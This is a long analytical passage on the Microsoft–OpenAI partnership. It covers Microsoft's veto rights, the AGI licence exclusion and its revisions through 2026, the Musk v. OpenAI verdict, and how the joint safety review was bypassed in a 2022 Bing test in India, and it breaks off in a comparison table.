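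Microsoft's power to withhold approval of OpenAI's conversion gave it considerable leverage. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have held up that money too. According to GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and completed the transaction on 28 October. Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion at the company's implied value of $500 billion. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work.

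Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology to bargain with, so it is impossible to say how much of this it owed to the approval rights. But the episode shows that the list of Major Decisions mattered in practice. Mergers were on the same list, so a board that wanted one would have faced a similar negotiation.

Over the weekend after it fired Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a proposal to merge with Amodei's company, Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, later testified that he did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, among others, in which Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical challenges. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were much more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly because of the obstacles Anthropic had raised,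 but he did not know what those were.

Microsoft's veto could have been one of the obstacles to the merger. The approval rights were still in force, and Amodei had known about them for more than four years if the New Yorker's account is right. Microsoft would probably have opposed the merger, since Nadella later testified that the worst outcome that weekend would have been for OpenAI's people to join the competition. But Sutskever did not mention the veto, and there were other obvious obstacles, such as the employees who, according to GeekWire, promised to resign out of loyalty to Altman. Their departure would have left Anthropic with much less to merge with. It is unknown whether the veto contributed to the failure of the talks.

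The proposal would have been a poor test of the merge-and-assist clause in any case, because the board was looking for new leadership in a crisis rather than stepping aside for a rival that had come close to building AGI.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit revealed most of these details but did not settle what they meant. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's claims against OpenAI of fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment before trial. She narrowed the claims against Microsoft. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that Musk had offered no evidence that it was unjust for Microsoft to keep any benefit it had received.

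The remaining claim against Microsoft was that it had aided OpenAI's alleged breach. Microsoft's defence at the trial concentrated on what it knew when it invested. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Microsoft called Scott and its head of corporate development to testify about its due diligence. Their testimony concerned promises to Musk rather than the Charter. They said Microsoft's teams had found no sign of any agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary, and that the company believed it was free to invest.

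On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. KTVU reported that she had told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal.

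The jury decided the case on the filing deadline, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. A ruling on those questions might not have resolved Amodei's complaint. Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed a donor who had given it $38 million, and a jury could have ruled for either side without considering whether an investor's vote on mergers was compatible with the Charter.

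## Microsoft's licence and the exclusion of AGI, 2019 to 2026

Musk's lawsuit also made the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI public. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is the Charter's definition in the singular. The contract needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Microsoft had agreed to this exclusion, whereas OpenAI had made the merge-and-assist promise on its own, so the exclusion should have been easier for OpenAI to enforce.

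### What Microsoft could use

The 2019 deal covered "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft could hope to build OpenAI's language models into its own products but would have no claim to a system that met the definition of AGI. Microsoft was only OpenAI's "preferred" partner for commercialisation, although by September 2020 it reportedly had an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

Altman defended that licence the following month in a text message to Musk, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote, adding that OpenAI kept the autonomy to release its work itself. Microsoft had the model itself, while everyone else could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface, which OpenAI could restrict or switch off.

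The contract's definition of AGI was vague. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what people earn, and it isn't clear whether manual work counts. OpenAI's announcement of the deal described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A model might do that and still be unable to do most paid work. In a dispute, the contract's wording would have mattered more than the announcement's, but a judge would have had little help in applying it.

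### Who would decide

Neither company's 2019 announcement mentioned who would decide whether a system was AGI. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would, and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". It is unclear when OpenAI first said this publicly. VentureBeat reported it when the board had six members, which probably means the second half of 2023, before the board fired Altman. Fortune (2024) reported it again the following May. The board may have had this power from the start, but the public could not have known that in 2019.

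The profit cap limited how much money investors could make from AGI, but an investor could stay under the cap and still have a copy of the most powerful system in the world. The exclusion was meant to prevent that. It also let directors who owed their duty to the nonprofit, not to Microsoft, decide whether a system counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms.

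The exclusion would not have made an AGI any safer while OpenAI controlled it. It protected the mission only if OpenAI was likely to be more careful with the system than Microsoft, and if the board was willing to deny the system to the company that supplied OpenAI's money and computing.

### Where the exclusion came from

None of the accounts of the deal names who asked for the exclusion. It almost certainly came from OpenAI, since it limited what Microsoft would get. The exclusion appeared in OpenAI's announcement, which Greg Brockman signed, but not in Microsoft's. Brockman defended it to the press two days later.

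OpenAI's leaders had worried about outside control of AGI for years. In August 2017, when Musk wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI, his aide Shivon Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. A year later, Altman sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI's investors, which covered how OpenAI might commercialise its technology and included a warning that it was hard to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". These exhibits, all on The Verge's list, show that several people had a reason to want the exclusion before Microsoft invested, but not who put it into the contract.

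No source credits Amodei with the exclusion of AGI. He may well have supported it, and it could even have been on his list of demands, most of which is unknown. But Hao reports that he was stunned to learn what Altman had promised Microsoft access to. That is slight evidence that he did not shape the licence, since someone who had worked out its limits would not have been surprised by what it gave Microsoft.

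### A dangerous model short of AGI

According to Hao, Amodei's group feared that the deal would make it hard to stop the release of an unsafe model. The AGI exclusion would have been little help with that, because a model can be dangerous long before it can do most human work.

Suppose OpenAI had trained a model in 2021 that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus but was poor at most office jobs. Suppose it had then decided that nobody, including Microsoft, should have the model. The exclusion would not have applied, because the model was clearly not AGI. The board could have declared it AGI anyway, but Microsoft would only have needed to point to the definition to dispute that.

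OpenAI's best argument would be Brockman's statement to Kahn in July 2019 that it did not have to license any given technology. If the contract gave OpenAI that freedom, it could have declined to license the model, and the group's fear was largely misplaced. But Brockman was answering a journalist's questions, and later descriptions of Microsoft's rights sound broader. Fortune wrote in 2024 that Microsoft "got the right to reuse OpenAI's models" in exchange for its investments. Waters reports that Nadella testified the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology. If Microsoft had a standing right to the models, OpenAI could not choose which ones to hand over.

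Brockman may have been right in 2019, but his view may no longer have held by 2023, when Microsoft committed ten times as much money and had far more bargaining power. If so, Hao's group was wrong about the first contract but correctly saw where the partnership was going.

Even a right to refuse Microsoft a model would have worked only if OpenAI used it before handing the model over, and people often discover what a model can do only after they have had it for some time. Once Microsoft had its copy, as it did with GPT-3, OpenAI would have needed a right to take the copy back or forbid its use. The autonomy Altman described to Musk was OpenAI's freedom to release its own work, and he did not mention any power to stop Microsoft from releasing it.

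OpenAI told investors in their agreements that the Charter came first, but that notice might not have overridden a licence, just as it would not have overridden a vote on a merger.

Apart from Brockman's statement, no publicly reported term from 2019 let OpenAI refuse Microsoft a dangerous model or delay its release. The contract, which is a public exhibit, may contain one, but The Verge's item quotes only the definition of AGI. The companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review models before release. Microsoft might have agreed to wait, since it sells to large organisations and would not want to be responsible for an epidemic. But then OpenAI would have been relying on Microsoft's judgement, which is what the group was worried about.

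In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that OpenAI have a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The next month he planned to write into the bylaws that OpenAI could not release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent. Either rule would have suited this case much better than the AGI exclusion, because it would have depended on whether a system was dangerous rather than on how much human work it could do. There is no sign that the Microsoft deal included such a rule.

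### A definition tied to profit

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies changed the exclusion by adding a second concept, "Sufficient AGI", The Decoder reports. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, even if it had not yet done so. Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion at the time. Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether the AI could generate these profits.

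A court disclosure supports the figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same number from Microsoft's planning documents of early 2023, by which time the company had invested about $13 billion. Microsoft's cap was therefore about seven times its investment, much lower than the 100 times allowed to OpenAI's first investors.

In December 2024, an earlier report by The Information described a more drastic change. In a passage that Willison quotes, it said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate those maximum profits, which came to about $100 billion for the earliest investors together. The two amounts are compatible because Microsoft was the largest of these investors but not the only one. The reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the original definition or was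 added to it.

The difference matters for safety because the board could still declare AGI on the original definition without asking Microsoft if the profit test was an addition, whereas Microsoft could hold up any declaration by rejecting the board's method if the test was a replacement. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that under the terms before October 2025, OpenAI's own declaration would have ended Microsoft's access, which fits an addition better.

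The profit test made commercial sense because once an AI could earn Microsoft everything it was owed, Microsoft would have little ground for complaint if its exclusive rights ended. But it is a poor test of danger, since the virus model from the example above might never earn anything, and a very good accounting system could pass without putting anyone at risk. By 2023, at least part of a term meant to keep dangerous power away from an investor depended on that investor's expected returns.

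### The talks of 2025

In 2025 Microsoft pushed to remove the exclusion. According to OODA Loop's summary of a report on the talks, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.

Nadella wanted the term gone even though he was sceptical about AGI. Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI's board said AGI existed, regardless of whether it did, and OpenAI's chief executive thought it nearly did. Nadella's doubts would have made the term more worrying, because he would have expected any declaration to be wrong.

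Neither Nadella nor Altman thought much of AGI as a measure. Nadella argued that the real test would be world GDP growing by 10 per cent a year, and in August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. The same article reports that, in a conversation, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That approach is reasonable for a research goal but awkward for OpenAI, whose board was supposed to apply a definition of AGI in a contract worth billions.

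### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new agreement on 28 October 2025, together with OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, in a statement both companies published (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not cover who would choose the experts, and Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

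The panel attracted attention, but the change to Microsoft's rights was bigger. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and would "include models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". This ended the 2019 contract's exclusion of AGI for models, six months before the press reported that the exclusion was over. The announcement did not define the guardrails or specify who would judge whether they were appropriate.

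Verified AGI would still have ended some of Microsoft's rights:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models
- its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%
- its rights to OpenAI's research methods, which would end in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

Microsoft's research rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, as well as "models intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI had trained the virus model after October 2025 and never released it, Microsoft would apparently still have had rights to it until 2030 or verified AGI. OpenAI could have refused to release the model to the public, but on this summary of the terms, calling it internal would not have been enough to keep it from Microsoft. The guardrails would not have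 prevented this either, because the announcement applied them only to models that came after AGI.

The announcement gives some support to the fear Hao reports, more than anything known about the 2019 contract does. But a right to a research model does not necessarily include a right to sell it, and the full agreement may restrict what Microsoft can do with such a model. It may also contain safety exceptions that a short announcement would leave out.

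Once the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to internal models but kept its rights to released ones. OpenAI could then have kept an extremely powerful system from Microsoft by never releasing it. This remnant of the old exclusion was useful only if OpenAI was willing to give up selling the system to anyone.

The companies said the new terms would let each of them "independently continue advancing innovation and growth". Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone declared that AGI had been reached, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which were set significantly above the amount used to train the leading models of the time. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and release some models openly.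 The companies gave no reason for extending Microsoft's rights beyond AGI.

### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that the day's news did not change the terms of their partnership (OpenAI, 2026). It said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were also unchanged. On 27 April, the companies announced an amendment that made both the definition and the process nearly irrelevant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the amendment as at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

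Under the amendment, as OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) describe it, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI may offer all its products on any cloud.

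Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Field concluded the same in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. They are very probably right, though the companies did not say so. The phrase applies only to the payments. Microsoft's exclusive rights have already ended, so they no longer depend on AGI, and its licence to models had covered AGI since October. That leaves its rights to research, which the amendment's announcement does not mention, so the expert panel may still have one question to decide.

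Both companies said, in the same words, that they wanted to simplify the partnership and valued flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability". This is plausible, since neither could easily plan around payments that might stop the day a panel decided OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, and got a cap on them and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for income it could forecast. Neither company gave safety as a reason, although it was the original purpose of excluding AGI from the licence.

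### What the exclusion was worth

OpenAI never declared AGI while the exclusion applied to its models, so the exclusion never kept a system from Microsoft. The threat of using it probably still gave OpenAI leverage, since Microsoft would not otherwise have pushed to remove it. OpenAI also wanted other things from Microsoft in 2025, including support for its conversion. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of what OpenAI obtained was in exchange for the exclusion. If OpenAI did use it to bargain, it had to give up the exclusion to get anything in return.

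The threat was effective partly because the definition was vague, so Microsoft could not predict when it might lose its rights. That vagueness would have been a serious weakness if a board had tried to use the exclusion for safety. The directors would have had to argue in court about the meaning of "economically valuable work", against a company whose servers OpenAI depended on, when the system already existed. A cautious board might well have decided not to try, while a board that mostly wanted to stop sharing revenue would have had a good reason to declare AGI early, whether or not the system was dangerous.

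The exclusion also had no defender apart from OpenAI. It was supposed to benefit humanity, but OpenAI and Microsoft were the only parties to the contract and could change the terms whenever they both wanted to. A more durable term would have specified the dangerous capabilities that triggered it, provided for an independent judge, and required the consent of someone with no financial interest before the companies could change it. The companies added an independent judge in October 2025, but the same agreement gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models whatever the judge decided.

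## How the partners handled safety and revenue after signing

On 22 September 2020, fourteen months after the deal, OpenAI announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft. Amodei, who had led the work on the model, was still at OpenAI but would announce his departure three months later. From this point, there is a record of how the two companies used their contract as well as what it allowed.

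### The GPT-3 licence

The companies described the licence differently. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, announced on the company's blog that Microsoft would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) did not call the licence exclusive. It assured outside developers that they could keep using GPT-3 through its programming interface, for which it had already received tens of thousands of applications. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) reported both the exclusive licence and the developers' continued access without explaining how the two were compatible. The exclusivity most likely applied to Microsoft's copy of the model, which Altman mentioned to Musk the following month.

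VentureBeat's *Microsoft gets exclusive license for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model* quotes Scott calling the model's "commercial and creative potential" profound and saying the licence would help expand Microsoft's Azure-powered AI platform. In 2019 OpenAI had preferred licensing to selling products, but it was now doing both.

Amodei does not oppose the licence in any account of his last months at OpenAI, and he later said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a conflict between safety and revenue, and mainly shows how quickly Microsoft acquired its own copy of OpenAI's best model.

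Musk, who had left OpenAI's board two years earlier, complained on Twitter that the licence was "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Microsoft's executives discussed his complaint in October. According to meeting notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order, they talked about the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's point of view. The notes do not prove that Microsoft thought it owned OpenAI. Nadella later testified that Musk never contacted him to say that the investments broke any special terms or commitments (Quartz, 2026).

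### More money and a sales target

In February 2021, about two months after OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, Altman was negotiating a new investment with Microsoft. He wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI wanted to make them "commercially successful" and was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He added that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

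The lines GeekWire quotes do not show which terms Altman was willing to change. He could have meant the profit cap, the licence or the size of the investment. He was also courting an investor, so he would naturally sound eager. But in 2019 OpenAI had made its investors sign a warning that the mission came first even if they lost everything, and Altman's email has a very different tone.

The companies closed the deal, worth up to $2 billion, in March and did not disclose it until January 2023. For almost two years, outsiders judging OpenAI's independence relied on a figure for Microsoft's commitment that might have been only a third of the actual amount.

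Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had described the goal as important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies.

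Murati's notes are strong evidence that the target existed, because she wrote them at the time and her job included partnerships. They are weaker evidence that Microsoft set it, because she was repeating what Altman said Nadella and Scott had told him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her testimony that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman could have passed on Microsoft's demand accurately, or he could have presented a remark about sales as a condition to motivate his staff. Microsoft declined to comment on GeekWire's story.

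The $100 million sales target was also small. It was 1% of the planned investment, and OpenAI's revenue reached $2 billion in 2023. Microsoft could not have expected $100 million in sales to repay the investment, so the target was more likely meant to prove that customers would pay for OpenAI's models at all.

All this shows that OpenAI was under pressure to sell and that its staff knew it. Showing that the pressure weakened safety would require evidence of a decision, such as cutting a test short or bringing a release forward to meet the target. GeekWire's account of the documents contains no such decision from 2022. But Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits, and they had no reason to include emails in which either company gave up revenue for safety. OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit as a whole, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, is that Musk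 mainly wants to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk had himself wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

### The $92 billion return

Microsoft greatly increased its financial interest in January 2023, when it committed the $10 billion. A memo to its board that month gave the $92 billion return as a "target redemption amount" that would grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI paid it, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

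The annual increase in Microsoft's claim may have mattered more than its initial size, since the nonprofit was due only what remained after investors took their returns. The first increase would have added about $18 billion to the claim, and four would have brought it to about $191 billion. Each year of delay would have cost the nonprofit money, so even a board that cared only about the mission had a lasting financial reason to want OpenAI to earn quickly.

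David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target amounts. The nonprofit's share was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%, compared with roughly a third for Microsoft. His percentage leaves out the leftover profits, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as successful as its founders hoped. But Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would have come out of those profits.

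When Musk's lawyer put the figure to him in court, Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft might have lost its money. He said Microsoft had spent a great deal beyond the $13 billion it invested and had backed OpenAI when nobody else was willing to. Bloomberg quotes him as saying the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". This is a reasonable defence of the size of the return, since investors who could lose everything usually ask for a high multiple, but it doesn't address how the increases affected OpenAI's incentives. The increases applied only briefly, because OpenAI's conversion in October 2025 replaced the profit-sharing arrangement with shares.

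### The Deployment Safety Board

The companies also had a joint safety procedure that did not come from the 2019 deal. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, the company's paper for the British government's AI summit, says Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The AGORA database of AI policy documents dates the paper to 26 October 2023 in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

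Amodei had left OpenAI by 2021. He may have argued for something similar to the companies' joint board while he was there, but no source connects him with it. The companies set up the board in the same year they agreed the $2 billion investment, so OpenAI could have asked for it in those negotiations. Microsoft does not mention such a link in its paper, and says only that the companies anticipated a need for thorough reviews before any law required them.

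In Microsoft's description of the procedure, the two companies define levels of capability, and a model that reaches one must go to the board before its first release or before either company builds it into a product. Staff then prepare detailed records of how they have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including attempts to make it misbehave and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. The review also examines what the model can do. Microsoft later reviews the finished product separately and can add further protections, such as content filters. It says the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

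This procedure, like the "second key" for risky releases that Altman proposed in 2015, would have addressed the fears of Amodei's group better than the AGI exclusion did.

Joint review is a useful safeguard only if the reviewers can block a release, and Microsoft's paper describes the board's duty to review without mentioning a power to forbid. It does not explain what would happen if OpenAI's members wanted to stop a release and Microsoft's did not, name the members, or give the number from each company. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, whose author worried that Microsoft could deploy OpenAI's models less carefully than OpenAI would, added a note when the board became public: "The details are opaque."

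### The release in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board.

Altman briefed OpenAI's nonprofit board for many hours without mentioning this, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces. As director Tasha McCauley was leaving the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

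Accounts differ on which model was involved. The New Yorker passage calls it an early version of ChatGPT, while Madhyamam and Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* say it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a report of McCauley's deposition, reposted by Sarkari Forms, she instead describes the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. According to that report, Altman wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model did not need the safety board's review.

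The model in the Indian test was almost certainly an early GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Microsoft could have had a copy in time, but OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023. The repost probably merges two of McCauley's complaints, one about the Indian test and one about what Altman said of a later model. "An early version of ChatGPT" may be a loose description of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

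Madhyamam reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but that the company later confirmed they had. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations against Altman.

This is the clearest known case of the partners failing to follow their own safety procedure. Microsoft released the model without the review it should have gone through. The release closely resembles what Hao says Amodei's group had feared in 2019. OpenAI was apparently the more cautious partner, but its advice did not prevent the release.

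But one test can prove only so much. No account describes harm to the users in India, and Microsoft says the safety board did review GPT-4, presumably after the test and before the general release in March 2023. No account explains why Microsoft skipped the review before the test. Commercial haste is the obvious guess, but the people running the test may also have thought that a limited trial did not count as a release. No source connects the skipped review with OpenAI's revenue target for the same year.

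### Bing and OpenAI's warnings

Something similar happened when Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of using an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The chatbot soon threatened users. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, reported that both companies were hurrying to reassure the public within two weeks of the announcement.

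Microsoft gives a more favourable account of the launch. It says it worked with OpenAI to look for ways of making the model misbehave, had a team of specialists test the whole application repeatedly, and released it gradually so it could fix problems before more people had access. It also limited replies in each session, because long conversations tended to drift. These were real precautions, though they evidently missed some of the behaviour that alarmed people.

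Microsoft reportedly skipped the joint review for the Indian test, but there are no such reports about the Bing launch. The accounts of OpenAI's warning and the board's approval could both be true if the board reviewed the model and Microsoft's view prevailed. In both episodes, OpenAI could advise Microsoft against a release but apparently could not prevent it.

The licence may be the reason, since a company with its own copy of a model does not have to wait for OpenAI to finish making it safer. One commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* suggested that Microsoft had taken the August 2022 version of GPT-4 and trained it separately, while OpenAI spent another six months training its own version on human feedback. The commenter was guessing from the dates and from the chatbot's tendency to repeat itself, but the guess fits the earlier arrangement for GPT-3.

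### What OpenAI's directors knew

The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley gave another example in her deposition, saying Altman had once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the Deployment Safety Board when only one had, Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports. Sutskever also accused Altman in his memos of deceiving people about internal safety protocols, according to the New Yorker extract on Readwise.

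If McCauley is right, the nonprofit's directors could not tell whether the joint board was doing its job. They were not members of it, as far as anyone has reported, and they depended on Altman to tell them which models it had reviewed. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

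The directors would have had trouble getting information even if Microsoft had never invested. When OpenAI launched its own product, ChatGPT, in November 2022, McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, found out from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was used to the board "not being very informed". Altman countered that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he accepted that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release.

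McCauley and Toner both voted to fire Altman, so their testimony is also a defence of that decision. OpenAI's lawyers tried to make its record look better when they questioned Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had criticised its approach to safety. She agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI was safer than Musk's company, xAI. That comparison doesn't show whether a model went through a required review.

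### Microsoft's informal influence

Microsoft also influenced OpenAI outside its formal approval rights. In mid-January 2023, days before the $10 billion investment, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers had signed up.

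OpenAI already wanted to charge users, because it had too few servers and had turned away 50 million people. Legal issues delayed the subscription by a few days, and it began on 1 February at $20 a month. Nadella's texts probably changed little, but Altman had invited an investor without a board seat to help choose a product's launch date.

The 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years, and Nadella acknowledged in court that one in ten engineers there would then be a Microsoft employee, as Luciano-Adams reports. The Microsoft engineers could have learned a lot about OpenAI's unreleased models, but nothing suggests that they interfered with safety work.

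After the board fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella offered jobs to him and to any employees who left with him. Toner testified that the offer made the employees' threats to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his return. Nadella then vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, though OpenAI's current chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. Nadella proposed mostly business leaders because, he testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

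## Whether safety-minded leaders would have been sidelined anyway

Amodei left OpenAI before most of these events, so they aren't direct evidence of what would have happened to him there. But they suggest an argument that he and his group would have lost their influence even if they had stayed. OpenAI's plans needed far more money and computing power than donors would give. Microsoft supplied most of both, and it wanted products it could sell. Whenever a safety measure threatened the products or the money, anyone leading OpenAI would have given way. A colleague who objected would have been sidelined, meaning he would have kept his title but lost his say over releases, contracts and the allocation of computing power.

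### Testing the argument

OpenAI's need for money is the easiest step to support. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reports. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified at the same trial, accepted that commercial AI products required a lot of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She may be right about a laboratory that only studied safety, but OpenAI had committed itself in the Charter to staying at the cutting edge, which was much more expensive.

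Amodei agreed with Altman about this. Karen Hao reports that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of the supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Many of his colleagues thought the idea absurd, but Altman and other leaders backed him. Amodei's research therefore depended on Microsoft's investment, so he could hardly ask OpenAI to do without the money, though he could ask for different terms.

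It is less clear that OpenAI needed Microsoft in particular. Amazon and Google also had large cloud businesses, and Anthropic later took billions of dollars from Amazon. Another cloud company might have accepted different terms in 2019, though it would probably also have wanted a say over mergers. Once OpenAI made Azure its exclusive cloud, it could no longer easily threaten to switch providers.

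The last step, that an objector would have had no power, relies mostly on Amodei's own experience. He could not secure his first demand even while he led the research Microsoft was paying for. Yet at about the same time he won the argument over GPT-3, which was much more expensive for OpenAI than a clause about mergers. His influence seems to have depended heavily on whether his aims suited the company's commercial interests. Two decisions are weak evidence, however, and he apparently never threatened to leave, which might have worked even though asking had failed.

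### Three explanations

At least three explanations fit Amodei's defeat in 2019. OpenAI may have been so commercially dependent that any leader would have yielded. The contract may have been badly drafted, in which case better terms would have held. Or the executives involved may have been at fault, in which case the same deal would have gone differently under other people. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence beyond the defeat itself.

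| Explanation | What else it predicts | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial dependence | Other leaders with the same need for money also give way | OpenAI reportedly dropped a fundraising plan when employees talked of quitting |
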